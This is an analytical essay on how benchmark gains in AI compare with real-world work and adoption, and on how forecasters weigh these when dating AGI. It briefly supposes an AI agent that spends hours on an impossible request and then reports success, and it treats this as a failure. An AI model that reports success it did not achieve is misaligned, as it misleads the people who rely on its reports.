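AI research is unusual work, and AI researchers are unusually good at using AI. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, covers a much wider range of work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer about 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators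 decide whether a reasonable client would consider its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

The best agent in October 2025 managed this on 2.5% of projects. Many of its failures and its rivals' were elementary, such as corrupted files, missing parts or a video much shorter than the client had ordered. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

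This is probably the best evidence for premise 4. The test used work that people had paid for, and people judged the results. Performance rose sixteenfold in 13 months, while scores on ordinary benchmarks also rose. It was too soon to conclude from the 2.5% that benchmark gains had little to do with paid work.

The index is still a benchmark, however. Its projects are fixed, so developers can train for that kind of work. Each project comes with a complete brief, and Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require talking with the client or working in a team. An agent therefore never has to find out that the client wanted something different from what the brief describes.

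### Programmers with and without AI

In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial to measure how much faster people work when they use AI, which neither the freelance index nor the company data show. The participants were 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved 20%.

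The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is out of date. Their misjudgement is still relevant because it shows that users can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. That is a reason to put little weight on the headcount survey at OpenAI.

METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025 and produced results in February 2026, had more programmers and newer tools. Programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change. METR thought both estimates probably understated the benefit, because some programmers had refused to join a study that required them to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. These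 may well have been the tasks on which AI helped most. METR decided to change the study's design.

### How the 33-fold gap arises

Naam used the internal data from OpenAI and Google to check the horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks. The comparison is a ratio of two task lengths, both at 80% success:

$$R = \frac{h_{80\%}^{\text{test}}}{h_{80\%}^{\text{work}}} .$$

Naam divides the length of task a model should handle 80% of the time by the length at which the company's own agents succeed 80% of the time in use. Naam estimates the first length from the model's ECI score, using the past relationship between ECI scores and METR's time horizons. With the ECI score of the model that each company's staff were using, Naam gets a ratio of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

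The hours behind these ratios can be calculated from another of Naam's comparisons. The best model on September 1 had an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons were about 12 and 9 minutes respectively. The table assumes that all the ratios use these two values. The last row refers to *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years.

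| 80% horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| In the company's own work | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Implied by the ECI score of the model in use | 6.6 hours (33 times) | 6.2 hours (41 times) |
| Implied by the best ECI score on September 1 | 26.7 hours (133 times) | 26.7 hours (177 times) |
| In the *AI 2027* scenario | 22 hours (111 times) | 17 hours (114 times) |

The two horizons differ in more than the setting, so the ratio doesn't mean that AI is 33 times worse at work than in tests. METR's tasks come with full instructions and a scoring program, while OpenAI's are the ones its researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI's success rates also count an agent as having failed to finish alone if it needed one hint.

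The size of the gap also depends on the choice of an 80% horizon. If METR's logistic curve is drawn through OpenAI's two October rates, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint, the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes, close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. The 50% horizon on the same curve is 2.2 hours. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon in METR's tests is about 40 hours, roughly 18 times as long. That gap is still very large, and calculating it doesn't require the ECI.

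### Objections to the comparison

An addendum to Naam's essay takes up three criticisms, one of which is that the ECI may not be the right measure. A forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that modelling assumptions determine the spacing of ECI scores, and that the ECI and METR's horizons may share measurement errors instead of corroborating each other. Converting ECI scores into hours could then give badly wrong results. But the error would have to be very large to explain the whole gap, which is a factor of 33, or about five doublings. At the rate of 5.4 ECI points per doubling between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, that is 27 points, more than the 19 points separating the two models.

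A more worrying problem is that the numerator is an 80% horizon, which METR's curve may overstate or understate by a factor of ten. Correcting a tenfold overestimate would lower the ratio from 33 to about 3, and correcting a tenfold underestimate would raise it to 330.

Another criticism, which has some support, is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Claude counts as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt, with a person supervising. Claude also generated some of the ratings, so nobody can convert the 26% into a horizon. A lead by Anthropic could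 help explain the ratio of 133, which compares the best model from any company with OpenAI's internal results, but not the ratio of 33, which compares the expected and actual performance of the model that OpenAI's own staff were using.

The third criticism is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to reach a speed that the hardware can't deliver. METR's tasks contain much less of this, because people have completed most of them. Suppose that a share $q$ of delegated tasks is impossible at every length, and that the agent's success on the others follows METR's curve with a 50% horizon of $h$ and $\beta = 1$. Overall success then falls to a level $r$ at the length

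$$t = h\left(\frac{1-q}{r} - 1\right).$$

An agent's 80% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. With no impossible tasks, this is $h/4$, where $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon drops to $h/16$, while the 50% horizon falls by only 30%. If 20% are impossible, the agent never achieves 80% at any length. A modest number of impossible tasks could therefore account for a fourfold gap at 80%, which would reduce the 33-fold gap to about eightfold.

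Still, the comparison shouldn't exclude every such request, because recognizing them is part of the job. An experienced colleague would often point out the problem within minutes, and the person who asked would be grateful. An agent that spends four hours on the request and then reports success has failed at that part of the job. A fair comparison would use the rate at which skilled people finish the same requests, which OpenAI doesn't report with its success rates.

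### When people change what they delegate

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. People tend to attempt more with a better tool. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual Codex users who had delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. Such a shift in tasks can hide progress in the agents.

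| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 80, with 50% success | 30, with 80% success |
| Hard tasks | 20, with 10% success | 70, with 30% success |
| All tasks | 42% success | 45% success |

The agents got much better at both types of task, but their overall success rate hardly changed because people had begun to ask for harder things. OpenAI groups tasks by how long they take a person, which removes part of this effect but can't remove all of it, since two three-hour tasks may differ greatly in difficulty.

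The bias can also run the other way. Researchers learn which requests an agent handles well and stop making the others, which raises the success rate even if the model stays the same. OpenAI's figures could contain both effects, and the published rates don't show which is larger.

### Why scores and work diverge

Automatic scoring is one reason AI does better on tests than in real work, because it usually covers only part of what an employer cares about. In 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' own automated tests 38% of the time. But when METR's staff reviewed code that had passed, they found that none of it was ready to use, because of poor documentation, missing tests or untidy structure.

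Real work also depends on context that nobody has written down. The programmers in METR's first trial knew undocumented things about their projects, such as which old functions other people depended on and what style the maintainers would accept. The AI lacked this information, and the programmers used less than 44% of the code it suggested. Missing context may also help explain why OpenAI's results varied by type of task. A training run that goes wrong often produces visible signs, while serving code has to fit a large internal system. This explanation is only a guess, because the published rates don't adjust for the tasks' length or difficulty.

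Small errors also compound over a long job. Suppose a job has ten steps, the agent gets each one right 93% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is

$$0.93^{10} \approx 0.48 .$$

The agent would score 93% on a benchmark that graded each step separately, but the client would receive an acceptable result about half the time. To finish 95% of jobs, the agent would need to get each step right 99.5% of the time. Like LeCun's argument about tokens, this calculation assumes that errors can't be corrected. If the agent caught and repaired half of its errors, it would finish 70% of jobs.

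Compounding also means that performance on whole jobs can improve suddenly after seeming stuck. If every project in the Remote Labor Index had ten steps that all had to succeed, an agent that scored 2.5% would have a 69% chance of success on each step, and one that scored 41.3% would have a 92% chance. The second agent would succeed a third more often on each step but finish sixteen times as many projects. A low score on complete jobs is therefore poor evidence that an agent is far from being able to do them.

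Much work needs a success rate well above 50%, especially where mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls 50% a low bar and objects that there are no data for success rates of 95% or 99%.

Reliability may also improve more slowly than average performance. Princeton HAL, a public leaderboard of AI agents, scores each agent's consistency separately from its accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research with tools, accuracy rose from 52.5% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.2% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while consistency rose only from 0.72 to 0.76. The two scales aren't equivalent, and these are two models on one benchmark. Still, an employer who looked only at accuracy could easily overestimate how much less supervision the newer model needs.

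### A fixed lag or a widening gap

If horizons in tests and at work double at the same pace, the ratio between them stays constant, and work trails tests by a fixed time. With a doubling time of $d$ months, the lag is

$$d \log_2 R .$$

For $R = 33$ and METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the lag is 18 months. A forecaster could then keep the benchmark trend and add that lag to it. But if horizons at work double more slowly than on benchmarks, $R$ keeps growing and adding a fixed delay would not correct the forecast.

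Naam argues that the gap is widening because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one. Comparing OpenAI's rates for March and October with METR's curve gives a rough check.

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
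| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The length of task that agents could complete with 80% success grew little, as Naam says. But the length they could complete with 50% success doubled about every five months, slightly slower than METR's pace. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming correspondingly dependable at short ones. Impossible or badly explained requests would produce this pattern.

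The 80% figures are also sensitive to small changes in success rates, because they come from extending a curve fitted to tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only about 4%. The widening at 80% could therefore be real or could come from the tasks and the method.

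The difference between real work and tests greatly affects forecast dates. Starting from 2.2 hours in October 2026, a 50% horizon in real work would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in late 2030 if it doubled every five months, or in the autumn of 2029 if it doubled every 3.6 months, METR's pace. METR's test horizon, extended in the same way, reaches that length in mid-2028. An 80% horizon in real work that grew by a third every seven months would take until the 2040s, but two measurements, with a change of method between the reports, can't support a forecast that long.

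Better data could settle the question. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies regularly publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own development, and Naam wants Anthropic to release figures as detailed as OpenAI's. More success rates like the current ones wouldn't be enough, because the tasks would keep changing along with the models. A company would need to keep a random sample of real requests from each period, including some tasks that researchers would normally do themselves. Skilled people would need to attempt some of them to show how many are possible. The company could then run old models on new requests and new models on old ones.

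In the invented example of changing delegation, the March agent would have succeeded at only 22% of October's requests, compared with 45% for the October agent. Success on the same tasks roughly doubled, even though the raw success rate rose only from 42% to 45%. Repeating the same-task comparison every few months, at several levels of reliability, would show whether horizons at work are keeping pace with those in tests.

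## What slow adoption says about capability

Most employers give AI few jobs. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that if AI were near human level, firms would be using it everywhere and the economy would already show the effects. Others attribute AI's limited use to the time every technology takes to spread. Patel calls that explanation "cope", an excuse for abilities the models lack.

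The argument has five steps:

1. Firms want cheap skilled labour, and they hire people all the time.
2. An AI with human-like abilities would be at least as easy to take on as a new employee.
3. So if such an AI existed, firms would use it on an enormous scale.
4. Firms' use of AI is limited.
5. So no such AI exists.

Most of the dispute is about step 2. Patel thinks a human-like AI would be easier to bring into a company than a person, because it could read all of the company's messages and files in minutes. Employers also struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, whereas they could copy an AI they had already vetted. Patel borrows Steven Byrnes's comparison to skilled immigrants, who join an economy straight away without anyone redesigning it for them. Firms would pay trillions of dollars a year for such labour, and Patel estimated that AI companies' revenue in late 2025 was about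 four orders of magnitude below what human-like AI would bring in.

Patel thinks the problem is that models can't learn on the job. At a dinner Patel attended, a biologist described looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher there replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel counters that each laboratory prepares slides differently and has many other small tasks, and that training a model separately for each would cost more than it saved, while a person can learn them all from a few explanations.

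The argument is strongest against AGI as Patel defines it, AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and weaker against lower thresholds. In a fuller version of the essay, Patel adds that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so a model that matched the median worker would be worth less than most people expect. Weak economic effects are therefore compatible with something like Legg's minimal AGI. The argument also applies only to the present. Patel expected AGI within a decade or two, and has since shortened that estimate.

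### Why useful technologies can spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the opposite view, that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) divides the path from invention to effect into four stages: developers build models, developers turn the models into products, users learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model mainly helps with the first.

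Their example of the later stages is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. In medicine, malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation limit what a doctor may hand over to a machine. An American Medical Association survey found that about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

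ChatGPT is a clearer example. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began to select the thinking mode automatically. The ability was already available, and people used it more because the product became more convenient.

Factory electrification is the standard historical analogy. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from one engine, through shafts and belts. When owners switched to electricity, many at first just replaced the engine with one large motor. The big gains came when each machine got its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines to suit the work. *AI as Normal Technology*, a summary of the debate, puts the first motors in the 1880s and the gains in the 1920s. Motors and power supplies also improved over those decades, so slow reorganisation probably wasn't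 the only cause of the delay.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a related effect, the *productivity J-curve*. A firm that adopts a major technology spends time on retraining and redesign. That work is an investment, but statisticians don't count its product as output. If $Y$ is everything the staff produce, $I$ is the uncounted part and $L$ is the number of staff, then

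$$\text{measured productivity} = \frac{Y - I}{L} .$$

Suppose 100 people produce \$10 million a year and the firm moves ten of them to redesigning its processes. Measured productivity falls by 10%, because statisticians still count 100 workers but only \$9 million of output. If the redesign later lets all 100 produce 25% more than they did originally, output rises to \$12.5 million a year. A graph of measured productivity over this period looks roughly like a J.

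The J-curve could be used to explain away any disappointing figure, so it should be tested by checking whether firms said to be in the dip are spending heavily on reorganisation. A firm that has bought a few chatbot subscriptions and changed nothing else isn't in the dip.

### Whether human-like AI would need the same adjustments

The main weakness of the historical analogy is that a human-like AI could help to redesign an office, whereas an electric motor can't redesign a factory. In many jobs, the AI wouldn't need any redesign. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed. Licensing rules would still hold it back in surgery or the courtroom, where the law regulates who does the work as well as how good it is. They would matter much less in marketing or software, where Patel's comparison with a new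 employee works best.

The two sides also agree more than their slogans suggest. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's position, notes that they too think current models and products aren't ready to have a dramatic impact. Firms have to reorganise partly because of what the models lack. A firm has to write down its unwritten rules for an assistant that can't pick them up by working there, so the effort of adoption is partly a measure of missing capability.

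Bayes' rule shows how much depends on step 2. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that human-level AI exists and $L$ the observation that firms make limited use of AI. Without human-level AI, limited use is close to certain, so

$$\frac{P(H \mid L)}{P(\text{not } H \mid L)} \approx P(L \mid H) \cdot \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} .$$

Someone who agrees with Patel might put $P(L \mid H)$ at 0.05, in which case limited use cuts the odds of $H$ to a twentieth of what they were. Someone who expects slow diffusion might put it at 0.8, in which case the odds hardly change. The value also depends on how long the AI has been on sale, since even Patel wouldn't expect most firms to have adopted a model released a month ago.

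### What the adoption, profit and revenue figures measure

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have recently used AI in any business function. Lichtenberg (2026) reports the latest result in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Gallup surveys employees, and McKinsey surveys people in organisations around the world. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Anthropic disclosed its revenue in a securities filing in November 2026.

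| Measure | Result | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| US establishments using AI (Census Bureau) | 25.0% | Mainly diffusion |
| US employees using AI at work, third quarter of 2026 (Gallup) | 53% at least a few times a year, 16% daily | Both |
| Companies reporting any effect on operating profit, 2026 (McKinsey) | 37%, unchanged | Both |
| Executives reporting no effect on jobs or productivity over three years (Yotzov and colleagues) | About 90% | Both |
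| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | \$17 billion, up from \$1.4 billion a year earlier | Both |

We can infer little about AI's capability from the Census figure because a single use counts as a yes. A restaurant that drafts its menus with a chatbot counts the same as a company that runs on AI agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) examined last winter's answers and found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to assist with tasks people were already doing. Only about 10% of the businesses the Bureau contacted responded.

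Other counts of business use are much higher because they cover different businesses. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figure with two of them. Among US businesses in the payment records of the finance company Ramp, 55.9% paid for AI in September. In McKinsey's survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation used AI regularly, but over a third of them worked at organisations with more than \$1 billion in revenue.

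AI use is rising steadily. EIG, a policy research group, gives 17.3% as the Census figure for November 2025, when the Bureau broadened its question. The latest figure is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier, so they aren't meeting more obstacles than they expected. However, Willison (2026) discovered, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, that an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question from October 19. Nobody yet knows whether the new wording affects the answers.

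Workers have adopted AI faster than their employers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. Firms and workers had access to the same models, so capability can't easily explain the gap. Part of the gap exists because large firms are more likely to use AI and employ more people. Bonney and colleagues found that 32% of employment was in firms that used AI. Gallup's figure for daily use is better evidence about capability, because people who have tried a tool and don't use it every day may have found that it doesn't help enough.

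The profit and productivity results are ambiguous too. McKinsey's 37% means that most organisations using AI report no effect on profit. The models may not be good enough, the firms may be in the dip of the J-curve, or competitors with the same tools may have forced prices down. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, which doesn't suggest that their firms had reorganised around it. Their answers also covered the previous three years, for most of which models were far weaker than those of late 2026.

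Revenue is the strongest evidence on the other side, because customers rarely keep paying for something useless. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to \$68 billion a year, about a fifteenth of \$1 trillion, so the gap Patel described in 2025 has shrunk considerably. Its growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. Patel had predicted that models would earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without automating all knowledge work, so he could accept much higher revenue and still deny that AGI had arrived.

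Low revenue isn't good evidence of low capability either. If AI does a share $s$ of work that would earn people $W$ in wages, and charges a fraction $p$ of the human price, its revenue is

$$R = s\,p\,W .$$

Suppose $W$ is \$30 trillion. An AI that did all of this work at 1% of the human price would earn \$300 billion, and so would one that did 1% of the work at the full price. Patel expects competition between AI companies to stay fierce, which would push $p$ down. If so, even AI that had automated most knowledge work might earn far less than the wages it replaced.

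### Patterns that would tell the explanations apart

New firms offer a good test of whether limited capability explains slow adoption, because they have no old processes to change. If AI is capable but slow to spread, a start-up built around it should need far fewer people than an established rival to do the same work, and should begin to take the rival's customers. If AI isn't capable enough, the start-up will have to hire for the same jobs. Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use at younger firms, but those firms may be in different industries, and a firm can use AI without needing fewer people. It would be more useful to compare staff per unit of output at new and old firms that sell the same thing.

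Firm size is a poor proxy for firm age. In the Census data that Willison charted to October, 23.3% of firms with one to four employees used AI, compared with 40.7% of those with at least 250. Tiny firms have little bureaucracy to rebuild, so bureaucracy can't be the only obstacle. However, many of them are shops or building contractors with little office work, and few have anyone to set up the tools.

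When firms already outsource work, slow diffusion is a weak explanation for their not switching to AI, because a client could send the same written brief to an AI instead of a freelancer without reorganising anything. Goldman Sachs sees AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, according to Lichtenberg, and firms often outsource this work. This suggests that AI spreads quickly where it is good enough and easy to substitute, though Goldman's evidence is a correlation across industries.

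Researchers could also track how firms use a model that doesn't change. If firms keep finding new work for it long after its release, it could already do more than they were using it for. If use levels off and then jumps when a better model appears, especially among firms that had tried the old one and given up, the old model's limited abilities were probably holding them back. Companies that sell AI have the records to check this, but they would need to separate the effect of better models from the effects of lower prices and easier-to-use products.

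Layoffs are the least informative pattern in ordinary times. Goldman counted 208,000 US job cuts that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank regards a larger wave as delayed. Its economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The next recession could therefore reveal AI abilities that employers had not yet acted on. Because firms cut jobs in every recession, the evidence would be jobs that didn't come back afterwards and that AI models could already do the year before.

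## How forecasters combine test results and deployment evidence

To estimate when human-level AI will arrive, forecasters have to weigh fast-rising test scores against adoption figures that fit more than one explanation and a few uneven measurements of real work. Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters' methods into four groups: expert surveys, prediction platforms, models of computing power, and extrapolation of measured trends.

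### Four ways to arrive at a date

Surveys, such as the 2023 one whose median date for human-level AI was 2047, draw on people who know the research firsthand. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer expert panel, whose median member expects AI by 2040 to be comparable to a "technology of the century". Respondents can take deployment evidence into account, but they don't have to explain how. Their answers depend partly on how the questions are worded, and may also follow the habit of past forecasters, who tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the forecast. The dataset behind that last finding is small.

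On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Users can update their forecasts after a new model comes out, much faster than an annual survey allows. But the question needs checkable criteria, and Sarma and colleagues think this makes its target easier to reach than AGI under most definitions. Metaculus's good record on short-term questions may not carry over to distant and unprecedented events. In a tournament on existential risk, skilled general forecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially after months of structured discussion.

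Compute-based models start from an anchor, such as an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, and project when developers could afford a comparable training run. Cotra's 2020 model of this kind had a median of about 2050. Putting newer data on computing power and algorithms into such models gives central estimates around 2030. Their weak point is the anchor, because estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude. If affordable computation grows by a factor $g$ each year, and the anchor is wrong by a factor $E$, the date moves by

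$$\frac{\log E}{\log g} \text{ years}.$$

A thousandfold error in the computation estimate moves the forecast date by about four years if computation grows fivefold a year, and by about twenty if it grows by only 40% a year. Forecasts from these models are therefore much more sensitive to such errors once the rapid growth in spending ends.

Forecasters who extrapolate trends project measurements such as time horizons forward, without relying on comparisons with the brain. They can't predict a plateau or a breakthrough this way, and they usually leave out deployment evidence unless they add a correction for it.

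Forecasts from all these methods have moved toward earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues think the agreement among independent methods strengthens the evidence for those dates. But the methods probably share much of their evidence. Surveyed researchers and Metaculus forecasters see the same model releases, and many have probably read the same extrapolations.

### What each camp counts as evidence

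Sarma and colleagues suggest that understanding forecasters' models of technological change is more useful than averaging the dates they predict. They describe three positions and note that many people hold a mixture of them.

| Position | Expected date | Evidence that moves it | Evidence it discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s | Scaling laws, growth in computing power, automation of AI research | Slow adoption and current models' failures |
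| Paradigm-shift advocates | AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, or the 2050s and later for the most sceptical | Failures on unfamiliar tasks, missing abilities | Gains on familiar kinds of test |
| Economic sceptics | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later | Productivity, employment, depth of use | Laboratory results and numbers of users |

Scaling maximalists include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who predicted in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Scaling maximalists can keep their forecasts despite disappointing adoption figures, because they expect more capable systems to adapt to each workplace and remove the obstacles to their own use. A plateau in capabilities would trouble them more than slow adoption. Sarma and colleagues think the most informative evidence will come from training runs that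 cost \$10 billion or more. If models trained at that scale are still unreliable on unfamiliar problems, the case for present methods weakens.

Another record on a familiar benchmark does little to persuade paradigm-shift advocates, since both sides expect such records. Some also argue that current systems can't invent the designs that would replace them, so even a large speed-up in AI research could just mean refining an approach that will fall short. Strong results on new kinds of reasoning would count against the paradigm-shift view, but there is no agreed way to tell real generalization from very good interpolation.

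Economic sceptics may accept that AGI will arrive by 2030 and still expect little change in the economy for years. They can point to research on the Danish labour market that found minimal effects from AI through early 2024, though that evidence is now old. More fundamentally, Sarma and colleagues doubt that adoption figures will gradually settle the dispute, because weak economic effects are consistent with both slow diffusion and the early part of a productivity J-curve.

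### The same evidence and different odds

An example with invented numbers shows how two reasonable people can see the same results and end far apart. Ana and Ben agree on a definition of AGI, and each starts with a 40% probability that it will arrive by 2031. They then learn that benchmark scores are rising fast and that results in real work are weak. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that AGI arrives by 2031, $B$ the benchmark trend and $F$ the field results. If $B$ and $F$ are independent once we know whether $H$ is true, Bayes' rule gives

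$$\frac{P(H \mid B,F)}{P(\text{not }H \mid B,F)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \cdot \frac{P(B \mid H)}{P(B \mid \text{not }H)} \cdot \frac{P(F \mid H)}{P(F \mid \text{not }H)} .$$

The last two fractions are likelihood ratios, which raise the odds of $H$ when they are above 1 and lower them when they are below 1. The prior odds are $0.4/0.6 = 2/3$.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the fast benchmark trend, with and without $H$ | 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.90 and 0.75 |
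| Likelihood ratio for the benchmarks | 3 | 1.2 |
| Chance of the weak field results, with and without $H$ | 0.64 and 0.80 | 0.27 and 0.90 |
| Likelihood ratio for the field results | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Final odds | 2/3 × 3 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 2/3 × 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| Final probability of $H$ | 62% | 19% |

Ben thinks scores would probably rise like this even if AGI were decades away, because developers train models on checkable tasks. Ana thinks disappointing results at work are normal a few years before AGI, because firms take time to learn how to use a new tool. If Ana persuaded Ben about the field results alone, his probability would rise from 19% to 39%. Persuading him about the benchmarks alone would have almost the same effect. They could make progress by looking for evidence on either ratio instead of arguing about the final probabilities.

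Suppose Ana now looks at five benchmarks, all rising, and applies the ratio of 3 to each. The benchmarks alone then multiply the odds by $3^5 = 243$, and after the field results Ana is 99% sure of AGI by 2031. The mistake is to treat the five as separate witnesses. Scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, so once one has risen fast, the others would probably do so whether or not AGI is near. The later ratios have to take account of the earlier results:

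$$\frac{P(B_1,\dots,B_5 \mid H)}{P(B_1,\dots,B_5 \mid \text{not }H)} = \prod_{i=1}^{5} \frac{P(B_i \mid B_1,\dots,B_{i-1}, H)}{P(B_i \mid B_1,\dots,B_{i-1}, \text{not }H)} .$$

If each further benchmark has a 98% chance of rising when $H$ is true and a 90% chance when it is false, its likelihood ratio is only 1.09. The five benchmarks together then give a ratio of about 4.2, and Ana's final probability is 69%. Ben can make the same mistake with adoption surveys. Counting five surveys as independent, with a ratio of 0.3 each, would lower his probability to 0.2%, although they might all reflect one fact about how slowly large firms change.

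### Three anchors that agreed

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, has tried harder than most to combine test results and deployment evidence in one forecast. In August 2026 it predicted when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It anchored the forecast to one test measure, METR's time horizons, and two deployment measures, which were how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and how much revenue the leading company earns.

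The speed-up calculation is simple. If $U$ is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, $U - 1$ is the gain over working without it. The group assumes that this gain doubles every $d$ months, so the time until $U$ reaches a target $U^*$ is

$$d \,\log_2 \frac{U^* - 1}{U - 1} .$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, used a current speed-up of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which puts the target 21 months away, in about May 2028. Based on METR's second trial with programmers, he treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for the current speed-up. Starting from that value would move the date to the spring of 2030. Much of the evidence for the doubling time came from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the first figure was a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the second was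 a different kind of average.

All three anchors gave similar dates. This agreement deserves some weight, but less than it would if the estimates were fully independent. Kokotajlo took some extra confidence from the anchors agreeing "independently", but the same people chose the parameters for all three, and the calculations share assumptions about how fast capability grows. The group acknowledged that its members might have favoured values that confirmed their existing views, and disclosed that one of them had seen results from the simple speed-up model before setting his parameters for the full one.

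### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic then led the group to change its dates within three months. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

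Lifland and colleagues got late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures for how much research it has automated, and mid-2028 by extending staff estimates of the speed-up, which they warned might be too optimistic. They also kept only the runs of their August model that matched METR's findings, and the median date in these was February 2027. But even the most aggressive version of that model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as METR's estimate, so the February date comes from a small minority of runs. The group has possible explanations for the mismatch but no firm conclusion. Such a large mismatch is also some reason to suspect that METR's estimate is too high.

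Mowshowitz read the same METR report and made only minor changes to his forecast, because he already believed AI companies' staff when they said progress was speeding up. But much of the agreement among forecasters in November comes from this one report. Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest influence on their new dates, and several other forecasters cite it too. Counting their forecasts as separate confirmations would repeat Ana's mistake.

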